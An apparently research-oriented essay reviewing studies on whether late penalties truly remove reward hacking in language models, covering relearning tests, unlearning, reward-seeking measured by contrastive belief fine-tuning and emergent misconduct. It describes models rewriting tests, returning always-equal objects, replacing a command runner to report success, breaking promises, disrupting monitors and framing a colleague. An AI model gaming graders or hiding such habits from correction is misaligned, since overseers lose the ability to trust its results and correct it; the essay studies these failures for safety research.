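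Wu and Tang found that models went back to rewriting tests sooner when they got less reward for correct solutions. If the corrected policy solves fewer problems than the control, it may hack sooner for that reason alone, so the experimenter should match the two on how often they solve problems without hacking, as well as on starting hack rate.

### A hack that returned in 22 steps

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this test on a reward hack. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming-contest problems. The proxy reward was the share of an incomplete set of tests that a program passed, while the true reward came from a complete set. The model could raise the proxy reward by returning an object that Python treats as equal to anything, ending the program before a test could fail, or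 adding a file that changes how the tests run.

Hacks first reached a sustained 25% of responses at about step 164. At about step 180, when the rate was 40%, the researchers copied the policy and trained the copy on the true reward. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while honest solutions recovered. After 80 steps, they restored the faulty reward, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, about 7.5 times as fast as the first time.

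This was a late correction, and the habit returned quickly. But the 164 steps come from the original model's first run rather than a matched control, which would have trained on the true reward for about 260 steps before switching to the faulty one. The corrected policy also had a head start, because 3% of its responses were still hacks. In the two-response example, a policy that starts at 0.4% takes about 7.5 times as long to reach 25% as one that starts at 3%, so a difference in starting rates could account for the whole result. That wouldn't reassure a developer much, because the remaining hacks are part of the habit that the correction failed to remove.

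Beigi and colleagues also tracked what the policy could report about hacking. They showed it a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it would pass them. The policy answered all three questions clearly for about 73% of the programs throughout the correction. In another copy, trained on random rewards, this share fell to about 15%, the level of an honest baseline. They restored the faulty reward only to the copy trained on the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether losing this knowledge slows the return of hacking.

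### Amplifying a tendency that a count would miss

A hack can also spread from a rate close to zero. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on Countdown-Code solutions, about 187 of which (1.2%) were hacks. During reinforcement learning, hacking then rose to a peak of 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, though more slowly in Qwen3-8B.

The control, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned without the hacks, kept a hack rate near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. Both versions started with nearly the same hack rate, but the one fine-tuned with the hacks had a tendency that training could amplify.

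The examples may also have determined which hack became common. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the checking function, one of the tricks in the examples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, never changed that function and changed the target number in every hack. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the only reason for the difference.

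Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack, and the hack rates of two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%. To test whether smaller models hacked less only because they had seen too few hacks, the researchers built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples and replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the honest solutions with hacks. The table shows roughly where the hack rate settled during reinforcement learning.

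| Model | 5% hacks | 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80%, reached sooner |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

Because the sets were the same size, the differences within each row come from the share of hacks. A comparison with the original run suggests that the share matters more than the number. Llama-3.2-3B's hack rate stayed below 20% after training on about 187 hacks among 15,599 examples, but reached 80% after training on 100 among 2,000. The larger set also contained far more honest solutions, which may have made the model better at the puzzles and given it less to gain from cheating. Honest examples may have had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-3B, which hacked on about 60% of puzzles without fine-tuning and about 19% after fine-tuning on the 5% mixture.

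None of these models had received a penalty before hacking spread. Their hack rates were low because the examples contained few hacks, so the experiment cannot show that a tendency to hack survives correction. Khalifa and colleagues could test this with models they already have, by removing the penalty from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after its hack rate had fallen below 20% and comparing it with the version trained on filtered data.

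### Relearning in machine unlearning

Relearning tests have been used more often in research on *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, objected that there is no reliable baseline for the number of training steps a model needs to regain a fact. If a model regains a fact after 50 steps, it may have recovered the fact from its weights or learned it again from the new training data.

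To solve this, they retrained the model on some of the forgotten facts and tested it on others. The facts had to be independent, so that the model could not work out one from the rest. Knowing when one organisation was founded, for example, does not reveal whether another was founded in 1948 or 1949. Any improvement on the facts left out of the retraining must then come from information still in the weights.

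Researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. One raised the model's error on the unwanted facts while preserving its performance on other text, another disrupted its internal activations on unwanted material, and the third trained it on wrong answers. After the unlearned models were retrained on four-fifths of the facts, their scores on the remaining fifth were at least 88% of the original model's score after the same retraining. Most of the information had therefore stayed in the weights.

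The results were different for facts that the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on the birth years of invented people and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high for the method that disrupts activations, but below 35% for the other two. A model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If fine-tuning brought accuracy to about 98% here, as it did for such facts in a related test, a recovery rate of 35% would mean a score of about 34%, which is hardly better than that model's.

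Models also learn reward hacks late in training, so this result should encourage people who favour penalties. But it comes from a single dataset, and Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Thousands of steps of rewarded hacking may change a model more deeply.

Researchers could adapt the method to hacking by penalising several exploits together, rewarding only one of them again and checking whether the others return. They would need a control because exploits, unlike birth years, are not independent. Models that learned to rewrite tests in Countdown-Code, for example, also began hard-coding answers elsewhere.

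Later work has also mostly found that unlearning leaves knowledge behind. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compares six methods and concludes that they tend to either leave the knowledge recoverable, sometimes just by emphasising keywords in the prompt, or damage the model broadly. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports an exception in a model that handles images and text. After retraining on 20% of the forgotten visual data, the model's accuracy on questions about that material rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. This small recovery could mean that the knowledge was gone, or that the method had made the model harder to fine-tune, which Deeb and Roger identify as a weakness of relearning tests.

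Copying a model's behaviour into a different network seems to make unlearning last longer. Lee and colleagues, whose bilingual model relearned Korean so quickly, also applied ordinary unlearning methods to models and then trained randomly initialised networks to reproduce their outputs. The new networks relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it:

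θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here θ_suppressed denotes the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β scales the noise, and α sets how much of the weights to overwrite. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged model's outputs. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute.

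A developer could try the same thing with a corrected policy, perhaps by training a checkpoint from before the hack, instead of a damaged network, to copy its outputs. The copy would learn any hacks that the corrected policy still produced, so the correction would have to work well first. In an arithmetic experiment, copying helped less after an unlearning method that left 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems and 62% on the wanted ones than after a method that left 1.3% and 80%.

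### How long the traces last

Enough further training might remove a hack that a penalty initially only suppresses. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in six interchangeable ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six, with no explicit penalty on the other three.

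The missing expansions soon fell from half of the models' output to almost none. The models could still interpret them in text, and still represented them much like the permitted alternatives. The ability to interpret them began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how the weights move. Their optimiser, Adam, makes each update roughly the same size, η. If t updates all push a weight in the same direction, it moves about ηt, but if the directions are random, it moves about η√t. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make a consistent push move a weight a given distance three times as fast, and random drift nine times as fast. When the researchers tried three learning rates, the speed at which the models' output changed scaled as expected from a consistent push, while the speed at which the internal representations were lost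 scaled as expected from random drift.

One model was retrained on the full grammar from many points during its fine-tuning. When retraining started after the output had changed but before the representations faded, the model relearned the missing expansions at three of the grammar's four levels much faster than a new network learned them. When retraining started after the representations had faded, the model kept an advantage only at the top level.

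A relearning test can mislead, as it did at the lowest level, where a new network learned the expansions within very few steps and the fine-tuned model always took longer because it first had to undo the suppression. Relearning also became slower at every level while the representations were still almost intact. A corrected policy that relearns a hack slowly may therefore still have most of what produced the hack. The relearning times come from a single run, and the fine-tuned model was compared with a new network rather than a model that had learned only the permitted expansions.

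The same pattern appeared in a model that learned English and French and then trained only on English. Its French output stopped well before step 100. If the researchers brought French back before about step 100, the model recovered it immediately, but after that it relearned French much less easily. The researchers also fine-tuned larger coding models to prefer certain formatting, and only in some cases found a similar gap between when a behavior stopped and when it became harder to relearn.

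If reward hacks fade in the same way, a developer could remove them by training long after the hack rate reached zero. But random drift would also wear away useful skills that the training did not exercise. Honest programming also regularly uses many of the skills a hack needs, such as writing a test function, so those skills might never fade. Luo and colleagues also found that pulling the weights back towards their starting values could preserve the unused representations throughout the run. A KL term that uses the hacking policy as its reference might have a similar effect, although it constrains outputs instead of weights.

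### Knowing an exploit without using it

Losing a habit is different from forgetting a language, because a coding model that never hacks may still know exactly how to write a test that always passes. Most developers want the model to stop using that knowledge, but few would want the model to forget it. When Beigi and colleagues compared several models after training on the faulty reward, Llama 3 8B Instruct was the best at identifying and explaining hacks but hacked less often than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size.

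This makes results from machine unlearning an imperfect guide to reward hacking. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the control had never learned Korean. In a test of hacking, the control probably already has most of the skills that hacking requires, so it may learn to hack almost as quickly as the corrected policy. Wu and Tang's models, for example, already tried to rewrite tests at the first training step. With a control like that, S could be close to 1 even if the penalty had removed nothing, so the experimenter should choose an exploit that the control takes many steps to discover.

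The corrected policy could also relearn quickly because it has retained one detail of the environment, such as the name of the function to overwrite. Giving both policies a new loophole would reduce this advantage. If the corrected policy still learned to hack sooner than the other, that would be better evidence that a tendency to cheat had survived.

### Returning to earlier training

A correction might also wear off when a developer later trains the model for something else. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that language models tend to return towards what they learned in pretraining, which it calls *elasticity*. The paper measures how well a model has learned a dataset by how much the model's predictions could compress it, since more predictable text takes fewer bits to store. Further training changes this compression more for smaller datasets. If the change were exactly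 inversely proportional to size, it would be a thousand times as large for a dataset of one million tokens as for one of a billion. Alignment datasets are tiny compared with pretraining data, so the model would lose most of its alignment first. The paper reports that the effect grows with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data.

Elasticity could work for or against a correction. Like the correction, a hack learned in a short run of reinforcement learning is a small, recent addition to pretraining, so later training might erode both. If the policy spent much longer hacking than being corrected, the correction should fade first. Deeb and Roger's results fit the idea that recent learning is easier to lose, since two of their methods removed recently learned birth years but not facts from pretraining. However, the theory of elasticity depends on an assumption about how the data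 are distributed, and the elasticity paper's experiments do not follow models through the whole of pretraining and alignment. It is also unclear how a rule about dataset size applies to reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own training examples.

Experiments on animals suggest that context could matter too. In *extinction*, an experimenter stops giving a shock or food after a signal, and the animal gradually stops responding to the signal. The response can return after a delay (*spontaneous recovery*), in a different place (*renewal*), or after the animal receives the shock or food again without the signal (*reinstatement*). According to *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024), animals commonly relearn the association faster than they first learned it. In *ConFER* (2024), a computational model of fear, spontaneous recovery happens because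 the link between the place and the memory of extinction weakens while the original fear memory remains. By analogy, a penalty might teach a policy to avoid a hack only on prompts like those used in training. The prompts that revive bad behaviour after inoculation prompting fit this hypothesis, but the animal experiments are not evidence about language models. Extinction also withholds an outcome rather than adding a punishment, so it is closer to repairing a reward than to penalising a hack.

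## Whether the policy learned a trick or learned to seek reward

A policy that rewrites tests may have learned only that trick, or it may have learned to work out what its grader (the program or model that scores its responses) rewards and do that. Both policies would earn the same reward in training, but a penalty for rewriting tests may affect them differently. The penalty can end a narrow trick by reducing the reward it earns. A policy that seeks reward may learn from the penalty that this grader no longer rewards test rewriting, and still hack wherever it predicts that a grader would reward it.

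A simplified model shows the difference. Let b be the policy's belief about the grader, from −1 if it is sure the grader penalises hacking to +1 if it is sure the grader rewards it. Suppose the probability p of a hack follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = c + k · b

where c is the policy's tendency to hack whatever it believes, and k is how strongly its belief affects it. A pure reward-seeker might have c = 0 and k = 2. It hacks 88% of the time when b = 1, and a penalty that moves b to −1 reduces this to 12%. A policy with a narrow trick might have k = 0, and the penalty might lower its c from 2 to −2. Its hack rate also falls from 88% to 12%. But if both policies then meet a new task that seems to reward cheating, the reward-seeker goes back to 88% and the other stays at 12%.

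Reward-seeking could even make a penalty look more successful, because one belief about graders can affect whether the policy uses many different exploits. When Khalifa and colleagues penalised hacks in arithmetic puzzles, hard-coding also became less common on other programming problems. The policy may have become less inclined to cheat, or it may have come to expect graders to catch cheating.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

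*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) introduces a way to measure something like k. The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal this, since a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward doing so.

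They therefore change the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as articles and company memos, that present a grader's preferences as established fact. There are about 4,600 documents for each preference. These documents describe only what the grader rewards, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate, unlike Hu and colleagues' documents, which portrayed how Claude models behave.

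Changing one belief is not enough. If a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and starts writing them, it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is

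R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

where G is the grader, D is the rival authority, f is the use of comprehensions and ¬f is the use of loops. Each R is the rate at which one copy uses comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users instead has a negative gap.

A rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues also calculate the gap in log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)). In the simplified model above, that gap would equal 2k if the documents moved b from −1 to +1.

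They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this partly to weak training of that version and partly to the original model's existing preference for the grader.

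### Reward-seeking in o3 and in models trained to hack

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a single reinforcement learning run that targeted capability and included no safety training. They used three neutral choices of coding style and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. From the early to the late checkpoints, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. Gaps between pairs of the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some other tasks.

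They then tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, but can finish its coding work only with that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
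|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the late checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high in the first copy as in the second, compared with about twice as high at the early checkpoint. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern. Both early copies broke promises less often than the checkpoint had before this fine-tuning, possibly because so many of the documents discussed honesty.

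Changing what the late checkpoint believed about the grader reduced broken promises to 9%, without any penalty for breaking them. A penalty might produce the same figure by changing the same belief. The model would then appear honest, but could break promises again if it came to believe that a grader rewarded doing so.

The method also provides evidence about test rewriting. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both models learned to modify the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version. The documents never mentioned the exploits, and learning only to edit test files would not explain a change in how the model builds lists.

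The gap in Kimi K2.5 rose much less, from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. The documents concerned OpenAI's graders, users and leadership, which may influence Kimi K2.5 less. That should affect the size of each gap more than the comparison between its two versions. If the difference between the models is real, two models can both learn to tamper with tests but differ greatly in reward-seeking, and their hack rates would not reveal it.

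### Why reward-seeking may survive a penalty

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account of the same work, warns that reward-seeking may be hard to train away. Developers usually correct a wrong goal by adding training examples in which it leads to different behaviour from the right goal. For instance, one game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin during training would expose the mistake.

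A reward-seeker can pass this kind of training by anticipating what the grader rewards on the new examples. It then earns as much reward as a policy that tries to do the task properly, so training does not penalise its reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from earlier work, in which alignment training generalised worse when a model was more aware of its graders.

The argument assumes that the policy predicts the grader well. When it guesses wrong, it loses reward, which could weaken its reward-seeking or just teach it to guess better. A policy that does the task without thinking about graders might also be easier to learn if honest work is always rewarded. Højmark and colleagues did not correct any of their reward-seeking models, so their results do not show which would happen.

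### When hacking spreads to other misconduct

Learning to hack might also lead to misconduct that no grader rewards, so a correction would have more to undo. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack the company's coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this result at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

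The researchers trained two sizes of gpt-oss and two sizes of Olmo 3, a family of models with openly published training data, on programming-contest problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one setup, the prompt described the loopholes but asked the model not to use them. In the other, the model learned about them beforehand from about 70,000 synthetic documents. All four models learned to hack in the first setup, at least with most training settings, but only the Olmo models did in the second.

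The table gives misconduct rates on two of the six tests and the average over all six. The runs with prompts are among the most misaligned in that setting. The document runs are all the ones that learned to hack.

| Model and source of knowledge | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 1% | 18% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
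| gpt-oss-20b, prompt | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Misconduct spread, but unevenly. In the run with the highest average score, most of it came from framing a colleague, and the other five tests averaged only about 2.4%. An Olmo 7B control trained without loopholes also became slightly more misaligned, so hacking did not cause all of the misconduct. In Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b, the documents raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began.

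Reinforcement learning without such documents or hints has had a different result. Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b discovered hacks on their own in a varied set of coding environments, and gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that ran its commands with one that always reported success. Both models then hacked more often in some unfamiliar environments. Their scores on Anthropic's six misconduct tests stayed close to zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before the training.

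Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. Gpt-oss-120b appears in both sets of experiments, and it hardly became more misaligned in Golechha and colleagues' prompted runs either. When they combined prompts and documents, its misalignment score fell. Most of the spread they found was in the Olmo models. But gpt-oss-120b did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, as did Kimi K2.5.

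Synthetic documents may also encourage misconduct by presenting reward hacking as a single kind of behaviour, which the model may already associate with bad characters. But some misconduct also appeared in the runs that used only prompts, so the documents cannot be the whole explanation. Those prompts asked the models not to hack, so training may have rewarded disobedience. However, when models that had discovered hacks for themselves were given a much sterner prohibition partway through training, their hacking fell only briefly and they did not develop broader misconduct.

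The experiments also differed in the variety of hacks. Golechha and colleagues' three loopholes worked on every problem, whereas the other environments required many different exploits. A model that needs many exploits may learn a collection of coding techniques instead of a general habit of misbehaving. No experiment varied only the variety of hacks. The KL penalty is a less likely explanation, because Golechha and colleagues set it to zero in the document runs and the other experiments did not use one.

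The models that discovered their own hacks exploited tasks when the scoring was fairly obvious, but often didn't look for a scoring rule they could have found in a file. This result and the 86-point grader gap in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the gap measures what a model does once it has a belief about the grader, not how hard it works to form one. Finding that a model has not become malicious also would not rule out reward-seeking.

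### Corrections designed by automated researchers

If penalties leave reward-seeking in place, another training method might do better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking, sycophancy and deception. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time and saw each other's results. They could not use the test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

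The agents tried to raise the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. If any benchmark fails to improve, the whole result is zero. The benchmarks for reward hacking included scenarios in which the model could see how an answer would be scored or tamper with a grading rubric. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect performance across the ten failures.

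Chen and colleagues checked generalisation in three ways. They tested on a benchmark the agents had never seen, which for reward hacking was a set of text-adventure games where earning reward conflicts with behaving ethically. They also had another model invent new scenarios in conversation to provoke the misbehaviour, and they repeated the training on larger models. The leading method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and the selected methods did better on almost all the conversation tests.

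Across the ten failures, 56% of the proposed methods relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and 28% on preference methods such as DPO. Reinforcement learning was rare because of the time limit. Most methods used the model's own outputs, and 63% added something to preserve its general abilities. This did not fully protect the model in the reward-hacking experiment, where the reported method lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 10 points. The method still passed the capability check, which had too few test questions to reliably reject drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

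For sycophancy, the agents' choice of training objective mattered more than their choice of data. Supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap. The agents closed up to 18.7% when they could add a KL term that trained the model towards the outputs of a frozen copy, and up to 26.4% when they could use any method. The teacher in the best method was a less sycophantic version of the model, produced by steering its activations.

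In an experiment on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), one method's gains on the benchmark it was optimised for did not carry over well to two others. It closed 70.9% of the gap on the first benchmark, but widened the gap by 11.9% on the second and closed only 2.0% of it on the third.

These results show that training can reduce reward hacking on several kinds of test at once. They are less informative about whether training can correct a hacking habit that a model has already learned, because Chen and colleagues used Qwen3.5-2B, a public 2-billion-parameter model that they had not first trained to hack. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

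The best method for deception suggests a way to target reward-seeking more directly. It trained the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so the model had to respond to the truth rather than the prompt's phrasing. A developer could similarly train the model to give the same answer to a user's request whatever the prompt says about the grader. But a reward-seeker could also learn to do this by concluding that the real grader rewards ignoring the grader described in the prompt.

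### Measuring the gap before and after a correction

The most informative test would measure a hacking policy's grader gap before and after the policy is corrected. Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b would be a good candidate because its gap is already known. The experimenter would penalise changes to test files until they were about as rare as in the original model. The experimenter would then train two copies of the corrected policy to hold opposite beliefs about the grader, using the same documents as before, and compare how often each copy used comprehensions.

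A gap close to the original 33 points would suggest that the penalty had undone the reward-seeking that came with the hack. If the gap stayed near 86, the penalty would have stopped the exploit but left the model just as likely to follow a grader. The gap could also grow, since a penalty gives the policy more practice at responding to a grader, and the gap grew during o3's training. A control run would start from the same hacking policy and train for the same length of time with the test files locked.

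Coding style is useful here because the penalty would never have applied to it. Another pair of copies could learn opposite beliefs about the hack. One copy's documents would describe a grader that rewards test rewriting and developers who forbid it, and the other's would describe the reverse. If the first copy returned to rewriting tests without receiving a reward for it, that would mean its earlier beliefs had been suppressing the hack. As with steering, this would count as a leftover habit only if the same documents had less effect on a model that had never hacked.

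A small gap would be harder to interpret than a large one. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively, and models that could recall a grader's preference when asked did not always use it in coding tasks. The experimenter would therefore have to check that the corrected policy remembered the documents as well as the hacking policy did.

No one appears to have published a measurement of the grader gap before and after a late correction. Højmark and colleagues used 36 fine-tuned copies of each o3 checkpoint to cover three coding styles and six pairs of authorities. A first attempt could cover one pair, the grader and users, and one style, the choice between comprehensions and loops. It would need two fine-tuned copies each of the hacking policy, the corrected policy and the control.
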